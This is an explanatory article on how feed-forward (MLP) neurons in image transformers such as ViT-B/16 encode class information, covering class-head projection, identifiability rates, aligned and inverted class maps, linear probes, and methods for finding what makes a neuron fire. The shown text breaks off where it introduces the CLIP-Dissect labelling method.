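# How feed-forward neurons in image transformers encode class information

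## How an image transformer classifies a picture, and what an MLP neuron is

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset. An image transformer, or vision transformer (ViT), is a neural network that does this by cutting the picture into small squares and processing them much as a language model processes words. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google introduced the design in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). They changed the transformer used for language as little as they could, and their best model reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet.

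The network alternates between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between the squares. Feed-forward layers, usually called MLP layers (for "multi-layer perceptron"), then transform each square's data separately. The MLP layers hold about two thirds of the parameters, roughly 57 million of the 86 million in the base-size model. The hidden units in these layers are the MLP neurons. Each neuron has fixed input and output weights, so researchers can study what makes it fire, what it adds to the computation, and whether the predicted label would change without it.

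### From pixels to class scores

ViT-B/16 is the base-size model with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. It splits a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. A learned linear map turns the pixel values of each patch into a vector of 768 numbers, called a patch token. The model then puts an extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. The class token's starting value is learned in training and is the same for every image. The model also adds a learned position vector to each of the 197 tokens to mark where each patch belongs in the picture.

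The tokens now pass through 12 blocks. If $z_{\ell-1}$ stands for the tokens that enter block $\ell$, the block computes

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}$$

$$z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

LN is layer normalisation, which gives each token a standard mean and spread before a layer uses it. The plus signs mean that each layer adds its output to the token instead of replacing it. The running sum is called the residual stream. After block 12, a token is therefore the sum of 25 vectors: its starting value, 12 attention outputs and 12 MLP outputs.

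Attention gives each token a weighted mixture of information from all 197 tokens, with weights that depend on the tokens themselves. No other part of the network passes information between tokens. The class token starts out identical for every picture, so any information about a particular picture must reach it through attention. Joseph points out in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* that an image patch can draw on every other patch, while a word in most language models can draw only on earlier words, so it is harder to tell which way information flows in an image transformer.

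After the last block the model normalises the class token once more and multiplies it by the class head, a matrix with 1,000 rows of 768 numbers. This gives one score, or logit, per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Each row is the class direction of one class, and that class scores higher the more the class token points along it. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) call these rows class prototypes in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*. CLIP-type models use the same kind of network but compare its output with encoded text instead of a fixed set of rows.

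### The MLP layer as a sum over neurons

For one normalised token $x$, the MLP layer computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \mathrm{GELU}(xW_{\mathrm{in}})\,W_{\mathrm{out}}$$

The matrix $W_{\mathrm{in}}$ expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072, and $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ reduces them back to 768. GELU is a smooth nonlinear function that acts on each of the 3,072 numbers separately. It leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and pushes large negative inputs almost to zero. Both linear maps also add bias terms, which are constants that most papers leave out of the formula.

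Because GELU treats each hidden number alone, the layer splits without any approximation into a sum over neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{3072} a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \mathrm{GELU}(x \cdot k_i)$$

Here $k_i$, the neuron's key vector, is column $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{in}}$, and $v_i$, its value vector, is row $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{out}}$. After training, both vectors are the same for every image, but the activation $a_i$ depends on the token. The neuron can therefore add only its value vector to a token, scaled by $a_i$. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) also defines neurons as activations after the GELU, and writes a neuron's contribution to a token as its activation times its output weights.

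GELU is slightly negative for moderately negative inputs, so a neuron can also subtract a little of its value vector. If we include the bias terms, as *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does, the layer also adds one constant vector that doesn't belong to any neuron.

ViT-B/16 has 3,072 MLP neurons in each of its 12 blocks, or 36,864 in all. ViT-Large has 98,304 and ViT-Huge has 163,840. Each neuron is computed once for every token, so a single image produces 197 activations per neuron and more than seven million across ViT-B/16. "The activation of a neuron on an image" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean the activation on the class token, the highest activation on any patch, or an average, and two studies that choose differently can describe the same neuron differently.

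### Keys and values: an idea from language models

A key-value memory stores pairs of vectors, each made up of a key and a value. It compares an input with every key and returns a mixture of the values, weighted by how well their keys match the input. According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), the inventors of the transformer noted in 2017 that the feed-forward layer can be seen this way. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster and colleagues then investigated what a trained language model stores in these pairs.

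The researchers sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and collected the 25 text fragments that most activated each one. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern in every key's fragments, such as being about television shows. To interpret the values, the researchers multiplied each value vector by the model's output matrix, which turns a vector into a score for every word. They then checked whether the highest-scoring word was the one that followed the fragment that most activated the matching key. In layers 1 to 10 this almost never happened. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5% of neurons, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess.

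In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) split a neuron's effect on a word into two parts. The static score is the dot product of the neuron's value vector and the word's output vector, and is the same for every input. The dynamic coefficient is the neuron's activation on the current input. One of their models, GPT-2, has the same dimensions as ViT-B/16, with 12 layers, a width of 768 and 3,072 neurons per layer. Annotators assigned 37% of the top words of its value vectors to a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors with the same mean and spread.

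The layer's output is a blend of many value vectors, whereas the word "memory" suggests a lookup that returns one stored item. In the 2020 study, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the top word of the layer's whole output differed from the top word of every individual value vector. A second version of the key-value idea, which *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) attributes to Meng and colleagues, treats the full list of activations as one key, which $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ maps to one value. Work on single neurons in image models follows Geva's version.

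That version applies only partly to images. A language model takes in and outputs words, and many models use one matrix for both ends, so the same vocabulary can describe what a key responds to and what a value promotes. An image transformer takes in pixels and outputs class scores, through two unrelated matrices. Vilas and colleagues conclude that keys may be interpretable in terms of image content and values in terms of classes. They studied only the values and left the keys to later work. Researchers find what a key responds to by running many images through the model and looking at those that activate the neuron. They interpret a value by multiplying it with the class head.

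The class list also provides a limited vocabulary for describing what a value vector encodes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, compared with GPT-2's 50,257 output tokens, and no class means "yellow" or "beak". Joseph gives the example of a yellow patch on a goldfinch, which might stand for the colour, the wing, the species, or simply a bird. A value vector that encodes "beak" can only appear as a preference for various birds, and one that favours no class may still carry information that later layers use.

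### Class-head projection

Multiplying an internal vector by the class head to see which classes it favours is called class-head projection. In language models the same procedure goes by the name logit lens. For a vector $u$ and a class $c$ with class direction $w_c$, the simplest form is

$$s_c(u) = w_c \cdot u$$

The vector $u$ can be a token at an intermediate point in the network or the value vector of one neuron. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) project the class token of ViT-B/16 at each layer and record where the correct class first scores highest. Joseph also projects every patch token, and compares this to deleting all the layers between the point of projection and the class head.

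In the real model, however, the final layer normalisation stands between the residual stream and the class head. It subtracts the mean of the token's 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies each number by a learned gain $\gamma$ and adds a learned offset. A neuron that adds $a_i v_i$ to the class token therefore contributes directly to the logit of class $c$ the amount

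$$\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\; w_c \cdot \big(\gamma \odot (v_i - \bar{v}_i)\big)$$

where $\bar{v}_i$ is the mean of the numbers in $v_i$ and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors number by number. The gain $\gamma$ weights some coordinates more than others, so it can change which class a value vector favours most. Dividing by $\sigma$ cannot do that, since $\sigma$ is the same for all classes. It does change the size of the effect. The more the other layers have spread out the numbers in the class token, the less a given addition counts, and for that reason the same activation can be worth more on one image than on another. The learned offset and the bias of the class head add a constant to each class that no neuron is responsible for. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) uses the same kind of accounting to write a logit of a language model as an exact sum over its units.

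Vilas and colleagues write the projection without the normalisation, while Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, take their scores after it. For the value vectors of GPT-2, Geva and colleagues compared the 30 top words with and without normalisation and found an average overlap of 64.5%, compared with about 0% for random vectors. The top results are therefore broadly similar either way, but their exact ranking changes, so a claim that a neuron's "top class" is one particular breed of dog deserves some caution.

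Only differences between logits affect the predicted probabilities, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged. Suppose a neuron adds 0.6 to the logit of "tabby cat" and subtracts 0.2 from the logit of "banana". The ratio of the "tabby cat" probability to the "banana" probability then grows by a factor of $e^{0.8}$, or about 2.2. If the neuron instead added 0.6 to every logit, the prediction would stay the same.

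### Class token or average pooling

Most ViT classifiers predict the class from the class token. The main alternative is average pooling, where the model averages the patch tokens after the last block and passes the result to the class head. Dosovitskiy and colleagues first found that pooling performed very badly, then traced the problem to the learning rate. With a suitable rate, both designs worked about equally well. The class head of DINOv2, a model trained on unlabelled images before the head was added, takes both the class token and the average of the patch tokens.

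The choice of readout hardly affects accuracy, but it determines which neuron outputs can affect the prediction. In ViT-B/16 with a class-token readout, the attention layer in block 12 is the last point where the class token can collect information from the patches. The MLP layer then processes each of the 197 tokens separately, and the class head uses only the class token. What the MLP layer adds to the 196 patch tokens in this block therefore cannot affect the prediction, while what it adds to the class token goes straight to the final normalisation and the class head. In block 11, MLP outputs on patch tokens can still affect the prediction, because the class token can collect them through attention in block 12. Schaffer and colleagues note that the patch tokens leaving the last block receive no gradient, so training never adjusts the model to improve them.

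Vilas and colleagues write that their average-pooling model is the only variant in which the final MLP layer can influence the classification. The architecture's equations show that this is true of the layer's effect on patch tokens, but not of its effect on the class token. With average pooling, all 196 patch tokens in the last block contribute to the classification, and a neuron's direct contribution in that block depends on its mean activation over the patches. A neuron that fires strongly on a single patch therefore contributes only 1/196 as much as it would if it fired equally strongly on all of them.

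### Decoding, writing and depending

Research on class information in neurons deals with three questions, and evidence on one of them does not settle the others.

Class-head projection and linear probes both test whether class information can be decoded at a given place in the model. A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activations of an already trained model. The two tests can disagree sharply. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares them in a transformer that classifies jets of particles from collider experiments, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At one intermediate layer, the model's own head scored 0.111 and a trained probe scored 0.977, so the information was present but not yet in a form the head could use. A failed projection is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent. A successful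 projection doesn't establish that the model uses the information, since later layers may overwrite what ranks highest at an intermediate layer, as *PatchLens* (2026) notes. The clearest case is the patch tokens after the last block, many of which decode to the correct class even though they have no effect on the answer.

Whether a neuron writes class information depends on both its value vector and its activation. A neuron whose value vector lies close to the class direction for "zebra" writes nothing about zebras on an image where its activation is zero. When it does fire, other neurons may add the opposite vector to the same token and cancel its contribution.

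Only an intervention can test whether a prediction depends on a particular neuron. One example is mean ablation, which replaces the neuron's activation with its average over many images. Ablating a neuron can change the prediction even if the neuron doesn't write any class direction, because later layers may turn what it writes into evidence for a class. The prediction can also stay the same when the ablated neuron does write class information. Gandelsman and colleagues report that many neurons in CLIP encode the same concept, so when they remove one, others make up for the loss. An unchanged prediction may therefore mean either that the neuron contributed nothing or that other neurons compensated for its removal.

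## Where class information can be decoded, layer by layer

Training fits the class head to one vector per image, the class token after the last block, so the head may not produce meaningful predictions for patch tokens or for any token from an earlier block. Vilas and colleagues tested this in seven trained classifiers by multiplying the tokens after every block by the class head. They used five random images per class from a subset of ImageNet that includes object outlines.

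### Class identifiability

For each token, the researchers sorted the classes by logit and recorded how high the correct class came. They define the class identifiability of a token as

$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{position of the correct class}}{|C|}$$

where $|C|$ is the number of classes and the top position counts as 0. With 1,000 classes, a token scores 1 if the correct class comes first, 0.999 if it comes second, and about 0.5 on average if the order is random. The identifiability rate is a stricter figure: the percentage of patch tokens that score exactly 1. Random guessing would give 0.1%.

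A score of 0.95 means that the correct class ranks roughly fiftieth out of 1,000, so the average score can be high even when the correct class rarely ranks first. In *Lab Note*, a January 2026 post on a personal research blog, the class token of ViT-B/16 has a mean score of about 0.95 midway through the network, but the correct class ranks first for only about 10% of images.

Vilas and colleagues found that mean scores rose from block to block in all seven models, for class tokens and patch tokens alike, with more variation among the patches. After the last block, the identifiability rates of the patch tokens were as follows:

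| Model | Distinguishing feature | Identifiability rate |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 12 blocks, patches of 32 by 32 pixels | 60.73% |
| ViT-B/16 | 12 blocks, patches of 16 by 16 pixels | 67.04% |
| ViT-L/16 | 24 blocks | 72.58% |
| MIIL | pretraining data with better labels | 78.52% |
| Refinement | extra module that aligns all tokens with the classes | 79.64% |
| CIFAR-100 | fine-tuned on a dataset with 100 classes | 90.35% |
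| GAP | average pooling instead of a class token | 52.09% |

The CIFAR-100 model has an advantage, because random guessing among 100 classes is already right 1% of the time. The average-pooling model's low rate is more surprising, since its prediction depends directly on the patch tokens after the last block. But only their average has to favour the right class, so many individual patches can favour other classes.

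In ViT-B/32, 95.58% of images had at least one patch token that ranked the correct class first, while the model classified only 81.71% of images correctly. Vilas and colleagues infer that even misclassified images keep some information about the correct class. That is a reasonable inference, but different patches of an image can rank different classes first, so someone who didn't already know the correct class couldn't tell which patch to use.

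### What a patch needs from the other patches

A patch token receives information from the rest of the image only through attention. When Vilas and colleagues set all attention weights between different patches of ViT-B/32 to zero, the identifiability rate in the last block fell from 60.73% to 0.12%, about chance level. When they instead removed the attention between the patches and the class token, the rate didn't change. Patches therefore build their class information from one another rather than copying it from the class token.

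The first intervention is much more severe than the second, which removes only one source of input among many. The first removes nearly everything a patch normally receives and puts the network in a state that never occurred in training, so general damage may explain part of the drop. Still, a drop to chance makes it unlikely that MLP neurons can recognise a class from one isolated patch.

The object outlines separate patches that show the object from patches that show its surroundings. The class could be decoded earlier and more strongly from object patches than from background patches, but in deep blocks the background patches also scored high. Either attention had carried information from the object to the background, or the class directions include typical surroundings, such as water for a boat.

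To separate these explanations, the researchers deleted one group of patches from the input and measured the other group in the last block:

| Patches measured | All patches present | Other group deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 71.91% | 44.70% |
| Background | 56.24% | 38.68% |

Background patches seem to get class information both from the object, through attention, and from the scenery itself. When the object patches were removed, the share of background patches that ranked the correct class first fell by almost a third, which fits a transfer through attention. But 38.68% still ranked it first. That figure may somewhat overstate the effect of scenery alone, because the remaining patches keep their position vectors and the gap they leave has the shape of the object.

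### Aligned and inverted maps

If object patches favour the correct class more than background patches do, a map of the class score over the image should light up on the object. Schaffer and colleagues checked this in dozens of models. For an image whose object covers the set of patches $M$, they averaged the logit of the correct class, $S$, over the object and over the background:

$$S_{\text{obj}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} S_i, \qquad S_{\text{bg}} = \frac{1}{|M^c|}\sum_{i \notin M} S_i$$

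The alignment measure $\mathcal{A}$ is the share of images for which $S_{\text{obj}}$ is larger than $S_{\text{bg}}$. A model counts as aligned if $\mathcal{A}$ is at least 66.7%, inverted if it is below 33.3%, and "unexplainable" in between. CLIP has no class head, so for CLIP-type models the measure uses the similarity between each patch token and the encoded text "a photo of a [class name]". For models that predict from the class token, it uses the patch tokens after the second-to-last block, which are the last ones that can affect the prediction.

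| Model | Images aligned | Accuracy on the same images |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 98.4% | 91.2% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet-1k only | 98.7% | 91.9% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet-1k only, with SAM | 6.4% | 92.4% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 92.2% | 95.6% |
| DeiT-S/16 | 1.4% | 90.6% |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 63.5% | 92.6% |
| CLIP-B/16 | 2.0% | not given |

DeiT is a family of image transformers with the ViT design and its own training recipe. SAM, or sharpness-aware minimisation, is a training method for finding weights that keep the error low even when the weights change slightly. Of the 25 classifiers, 19 were aligned, four were inverted and two fell in between. Every CLIP-type model was inverted, and the highest value among them was 22.5%. Accuracy doesn't predict the outcome. Neither does architecture, since the two versions of ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet-1k have the same design and training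 images but nearly opposite maps.

Schaffer and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. The length of the token vectors isn't responsible, because DeiT-S/16 stayed at 1.3% when they compared only the vectors' directions. For CLIP-type models, they suspected the training loss, which scores each caption for an image relative to the other captions in the batch. But a model they trained with a loss that scores each image-caption pair separately was inverted too.

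The result can also vary within one model, depending on the layer and the type of image. In the second-to-last layer of DINOv2-L/14, the maps were inverted for images of animals and showed no clear tendency for other images. In the last layer, the maps showed no clear tendency for animals and were aligned for other images.

These findings narrow the scope of the earlier study more than they contradict it. Vilas and colleagues worked mainly with ordinary ViT classifiers and didn't test DeiT, SAM-trained models or CLIP. Schaffer and colleagues also tested four of the models from that study, and all four were at least 97% aligned.

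The two measures also differ in that identifiability compares classes within one patch, while alignment compares patches for one class. Suppose an object patch gives "zebra" a logit of −1 and every other class −5, while a background patch gives "zebra" 3 and "savanna" 4. "Zebra" has the highest logit in the object patch but not in the background patch, yet the map for "zebra" is brighter on the background because 3 is higher than −1. An inverted model could therefore have a high identifiability rate.

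### Why identical predictions can produce opposite maps

Schaffer and colleagues also proved that a perfect classifier can have either an aligned or an inverted map. Their proof uses a toy image of $N$ numbers. One number, at a random position, is the object, and its distribution depends on the class. The others are noise, independent of the class.

Let $E_{i,n}$ be the evidence that the number at position $n$ is an object of class $i$. This is proportional to how much likelier the number is under class $i$ than under the background noise. The object could be anywhere, so the best possible classifier adds up the evidence from all positions:

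$$\text{logit}_i = \log v_i + \beta_i, \qquad v_i = \sum_{n=1}^{N} E_{i,n}$$

The constant $\beta_i$ depends on how common the class is and how widely its values spread.

A transformer with a single attention layer can compute this exactly:

1. Each patch token starts out holding its own evidence $E_{i,n}$ for every class. The class token starts out holding zeros.
2. Attention treats all tokens equally and adds the total evidence, multiplied by a fixed number $\alpha$, to every token. The class token now holds $\alpha v_i$, and each patch token holds $E_{i,n} + \alpha v_i$.
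3. The head divides by $\alpha$, takes the logarithm and adds $\beta_i$.

For the class token, $\alpha$ cancels and the result is the optimal logit. For a patch token, the same head gives

$$\log\left(v_i + \frac{E_{i,n}}{\alpha}\right) + \beta_i$$

and here $\alpha$ doesn't cancel. If it is positive, patches with more evidence score higher. If it is negative, they score lower.

Take three patches with evidence 8 for the object and 1 for each of the two background patches, so that the total is 10, and let $\beta_i$ be 0:

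| $\alpha$ | Class token | Object patch | Background patch | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 2.89 | 2.40 | aligned |
| −1 | 2.30 | 0.69 | 2.20 | inverted |
| 100 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 2.30 | almost flat |

The theorem holds for every $\alpha > 0$ and every $\alpha \le -1$, on average over images, provided that the class differs at all from the background. All these versions produce the same logits and therefore have the same training loss, so the loss alone does not favor any of them.

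The toy model has one attention layer, no MLP layer, and a head with a logarithm that real classifiers lack. Schaffer and colleagues show that without the logarithm, the three kinds of map remain and the predicted class is still optimal, but the probabilities are no longer exact. The proof shows that a model can be inverted without losing accuracy, but it can't be used to predict which real models will be inverted.

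To answer that question, they trained small 12-layer transformers on artificial images with an object patch placed in noise. The strength of the object relative to the noise had the largest influence. Classifiers tended towards aligned maps when the noise was stronger and towards inverted maps when the object was stronger. But for one setting of the CLIP-type models, three training runs that differed only in random seed produced one aligned, one inverted and one unexplainable model.

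An inverted map shows that the class head is unsuited to decoding that model's patch tokens. The head fits the class token, and at least one attention layer lies between a patch token and the class token. That layer's matrices can reverse or rotate whatever the patch contains. The same problem arises when researchers project a neuron's value vector onto the classes, if that neuron acts on patch tokens before the last attention layer, because a vector that points away from "zebra" could end up as evidence for zebras.

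In the toy model, the inverted map highlights the background even though the background contains no class information by construction. Inversion therefore doesn't show that the object patches lack class information, or that the model relies on the background. The 1.4% value for DeiT-S/16 reflects a very regular pattern, since flipping the sign of the maps would make the object brighter than the background in almost 99% of images.

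Decoding the same kind of model in a different way can also change where class information appears. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, scored each patch of a supervised ViT-B/16 by its similarity to the final class token rather than to a class direction. The highest-scoring patch fell inside the object's bounding box in only 42.7% of images, compared with 68.4% for a convolutional network. They conclude that the model uses background patches as a shortcut for storing what the whole image shows.

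Their masking test limits that conclusion. Hiding more than half of the patches, starting with the highest-scoring, didn't reduce accuracy, but hiding 70% starting with the lowest-scoring cut it by up to 60%. The prediction therefore depends mostly on pixels in low-scoring patches. Background tokens may well hold class information in late layers, but much of it must have come from the object.

### Linear probes inside a block

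Researchers train a separate linear probe for each place they want to test, which avoids the problem of a fixed head. In *Lab Note*, probes on the class token of ViT-B/16 performed much better than the class head in the earlier layers, so the class token holds class information there in a different form from the final layer.

This makes results that rely only on the head harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on blurred images and found that the correct class then ranked first at an earlier layer for such images. The model may have recognised the class earlier, or it may only have converted the information earlier into a form the head can use.

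Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, are among the few to have probed MLP neurons directly. They used a base-size ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, and trained probes on the class token at eight points in every block. The 11 test datasets included CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, and versions of it with added noise, blur or snow. The accuracies below, in percent, are each from the best block:

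| Dataset | MLP input (768 numbers) | Before GELU (3,072) | Neuron activations (3,072) | MLP output (768) | Block output (768) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with speckle noise | 59.95 | 59.90 | 63.35 | 58.00 | 59.80 |
| CIFAR-10 with motion blur | 67.75 | 66.80 | 71.15 | 60.90 | 67.75 |
| Sketches | 33.07 | 31.11 | 34.90 | 28.45 | 32.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.20 | 92.28 | 85.30 | 89.98 | 92.07 |
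| Pets | 89.51 | 88.47 | 83.46 | 85.80 | 89.18 |

Neuron activations gave the best result on seven of the 11 datasets, all containing corrupted photographs, clip art or sketches, which differ strongly from the pretraining images. They did worse than the block output on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of flowers and pets, and about as well on CIFAR-100. On unfamiliar images, the activations were most useful in intermediate blocks, and accuracy dropped sharply in the final ones. Fine-tuning the whole model on a dataset made the last layers the best place to probe.

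Width alone does not seem to explain the neurons' advantage. A probe on the activations has four times as many inputs as a probe on the block output, which makes it easier to separate classes with a linear rule. But the layer just before the GELU is equally wide and shows no such gain. A probe there scores 59.90% on speckle noise, compared with 63.35% after the GELU.

This comparison proves less than it seems to, however. The values before the GELU are a linear function of the MLP input $x$. For a probe with weights $u$,

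$$(xW_{\text{in}}) \cdot u = x \cdot (W_{\text{in}}u)$$

so any linear rule that works on the 3,072 values also exists for the original 768. The extra width adds nothing a linear probe could use, and the two columns should be nearly equal, as they are on speckle noise. The gain must come from the nonlinearity, but it needn't come from anything the neurons have learned. Even random key vectors followed by a GELU would give a probe new combinations of the input to work with. A layer of random neurons of the same width would be the right control, and Odonnat and colleagues don't include one.

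On CIFAR-10, flowers and pets, linear probes scored lower on the neurons' activations than on the MLP output, but the activations hold at least as much class information. The output is a linear function of the activations, so every linear rule that works on the output has an equivalent for the activations. With ideal training, a probe on the activations would therefore do at least as well. On CIFAR-10 it reached only 85.30%, compared with 89.98% for the output, so it failed to find the best rule, perhaps because it overfitted the larger number of inputs.

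$W_{\text{out}}$ can cause the drop from 63.35% to 58.00% on speckle noise because it compresses 3,072 numbers into 768. Some of what the neurons respond to never reaches the residual stream in linearly decodable form, at least for images unlike the training data. The probes covered only the class token, so the results don't show how well the same neurons separate classes when they act on patches.

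*Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) probed each layer of CLIP ViT-L/14. The class token gave lower accuracy than ordinary patch tokens in the middle layers and overtook them only in the final layers.

### Information that is present but has no effect

Most of the identifiability rates that Vilas and colleagues report for the last block are for tokens that don't affect the model's prediction. *Later Is Better* (2026), a study of how to speed up image transformers by merging similar tokens, provides direct evidence. Merging patch tokens after the last layer's attention step did not change the logits on 300 noisy images, apart from a rounding error of about two millionths at an extreme setting. Class information can probably be decoded so well from these patch tokens because the same weights process them and the class token.

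Vilas and colleagues argue that probes are especially prone to finding information that the model doesn't use. They trained probes for every token position and layer of ViT-B/32, with ten examples per class. In some inner layers, the probes were more accurate than the class head. They then removed patches in order of their probe scores and found that these scores didn't significantly predict which patches mattered for the model's accuracy. Scores based on the class head did predict this, and the model kept its accuracy when up to 60% of the patches were removed, starting with the lowest-scoring.

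The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the researchers used a gradient for the class head but not for the probes. The gradient measured how much the class token's score would improve if the token attended more to a given patch. For the probes, they used only how well the class could be decoded from each patch. The gradient includes information about how the model works that a decoding score lacks, so the class head's better result may come from the gradient and not from the head itself.

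Shuffling tokens between images is a more direct test. *Lab Note* describes an experiment on five pretrained models that swapped the class tokens among a batch of 128 images at one layer, so that each image continued through the model with another image's class token. Probes showed that class information built up gradually in the class token from early on, but swapping the tokens affected accuracy only in the last few layers. The CLIP result is weak evidence, because that version of the model predicted from the average of the patch tokens and never used its class token. In the other models, the late layers could evidently collect the information they needed from the patch tokens again.

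An unchanged prediction shows that the model can do without the early class token, but the model may still use that token's information when it is available. The post's conclusion that the early information is never used is therefore too strong. A follow-up post from February, *lab notes* (2026), supports the weaker reading. The blogger swapped the class tokens of ViT-B/16 at one layer and then probed the later layers. Class information returned, but less readily in the middle layers than in the early and late ones, so some of the information in the middle layers does come from earlier class tokens.

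A second experiment in that post used the last four blocks of DINOv2-base. It replaced the class token with a random vector from a learned distribution and decoded the class from the next block's output. In blocks 9 and 10, the random vectors worked better than the model's own class token, while in blocks 11 and 12 the model's own token worked as well or better. The blogger describes these results as preliminary. Together, the swaps suggest that when a neuron in an early block adds class information to the class token, that information has little effect on the prediction, even if a probe can detect it.

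Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found the same late onset with a more precise method. They fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 to count black shapes on a grid, then copied single tokens from one image's computation into another's and checked whether the predicted count changed. By the middle layers, a probe could read the count from the class token with over 90% accuracy, but copying that token changed the prediction only in the final layers. In those final layers, a probe could also read the count with over 90% accuracy from patch tokens that showed an object, but copying those tokens did not change the prediction.

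In the middle layers, probes recovered the count from these object tokens only poorly, yet copying one into another image could change the model's answer. Replacing a shape's token in a one-shape image with the token of the same shape from a two-shape image made the model answer "two". Counting squares is far simpler than recognising a thousand kinds of object, so the pattern may not carry over in detail. But a weak probe result is no reason to dismiss a token, since the object tokens affected the count most in the layers where probes recovered it poorly.

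## What makes a neuron fire

An MLP neuron fires when the token it receives points along the neuron's key vector. A person can learn almost nothing from the numbers in that vector, so researchers find or create images that activate the neuron strongly and look for what those images have in common.

### Images that activate a neuron most

The simplest way to find what makes a neuron fire is to run a large set of images through the model, record the neuron's activation on each, and look at the few that activate it most. A heat map of the activation on every patch shows which part of the picture the neuron responds to. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) describe a neuron in block 5 of ViT-B/16 whose top image shows a lizard on a gravel road. The heat map is bright on the gravel and dark on the lizard, although the picture alone suggests that the neuron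 responds to lizards.

Heat maps become less informative in deep blocks, where attention has already moved information between patches. Ghiasi and colleagues found that neurons in the last block, such as one that responds to shopping carts, activate fairly evenly across the whole image.

The image collection also limits what the method can find. If it has no pictures of gravel, the method will miss a neuron that responds to gravel. ImageNet has more than a hundred classes of dog, so a neuron that responds to fur may look like one that responds to dogs. Ranking images by their average activation over all patches favours patterns that fill the picture, while ranking them by their highest patch activation favours small details.

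The top images also show only the extreme end of a neuron's behaviour, since 20 images out of 50,000 are the top 0.04%. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4, a language model that also accepts images, whether a neuron's top images shared one visual feature. Fewer neurons passed this test as the researchers showed the model more images, up to 50.

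They also tested whether top images can predict a neuron's response to new ones. They gave GPT-5.4 the top 20 images and heat maps for randomly chosen neurons of OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, an open version of CLIP. It then classified ten new images per neuron as activating or not, and was right 79.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test was fairly easy, because five of the ten were the neuron's next-highest images and the other five came from the bottom half of its range. It doesn't show how well the top images predict moderate activations, which are far more common.

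### Images optimised to activate a neuron

Instead of searching a collection, researchers can create an image for one neuron. They start from random noise and repeatedly change the pixels in the direction that increases the neuron's activation. Researchers had long done this with convolutional networks, an older type of image model. In 2022, Ghiasi and colleagues made it work across 38 image transformers and related models. For neuron $i$, they looked for the image $x$ that maximises

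$$\sum_k \Big[\sum_p a_{i,p}\big(t_k(x)\big) - \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}\big(t_k(x)\big)\Big]$$

where $a_{i,p}$ is the activation on patch $p$ and TV, the total variation, measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. Subtracting it discourages the speckled patterns that can excite a network without resembling anything. Each $t_k$ shifts the image, changes its colours and adds noise, so that the result doesn't depend on exact pixel values. The procedure used eight such copies per step and ran for 400 steps.

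The method produced recognisable images for MLP neurons but mostly high-frequency noise for the queries, keys and values of attention, the vectors that determine which positions an attention layer draws on and what it copies from them. Ghiasi and colleagues suspect that this is because of width. Queries, keys and values have 768 numbers each, so each number may have to carry many features at once, while the MLP layer can spread features over 3,072 hidden units.

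The nonlinearity is another possible explanation. Attention uses queries and keys only through their dot products, and rotating both by the same matrix $R$ within an attention head leaves these products unchanged, since $(qR)\cdot(kR) = q\cdot k$. Little in training therefore favors giving any single coordinate its own meaning. But GELU acts on each hidden unit of the MLP separately, so rotating the hidden units would change what the layer computes. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, because the MLP hidden layers were both wider and the only place where units were measured after a nonlinearity.

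An optimised image can suggest too narrow a description of what a neuron responds to. For one neuron in a CLIP model, optimisation produced an image of a crowd, but the natural images that activated it most showed repeated objects of many kinds. The neuron seems to respond to repetition, of which a crowd is one example. For this reason, Ghiasi and colleagues showed every optimised image next to natural ones.

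### Automatic labels

Even a base-size model has too many MLP neurons for people to inspect one by one. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, automated the work with CLIP, which can score how well any text fits any image. Their method has three steps:

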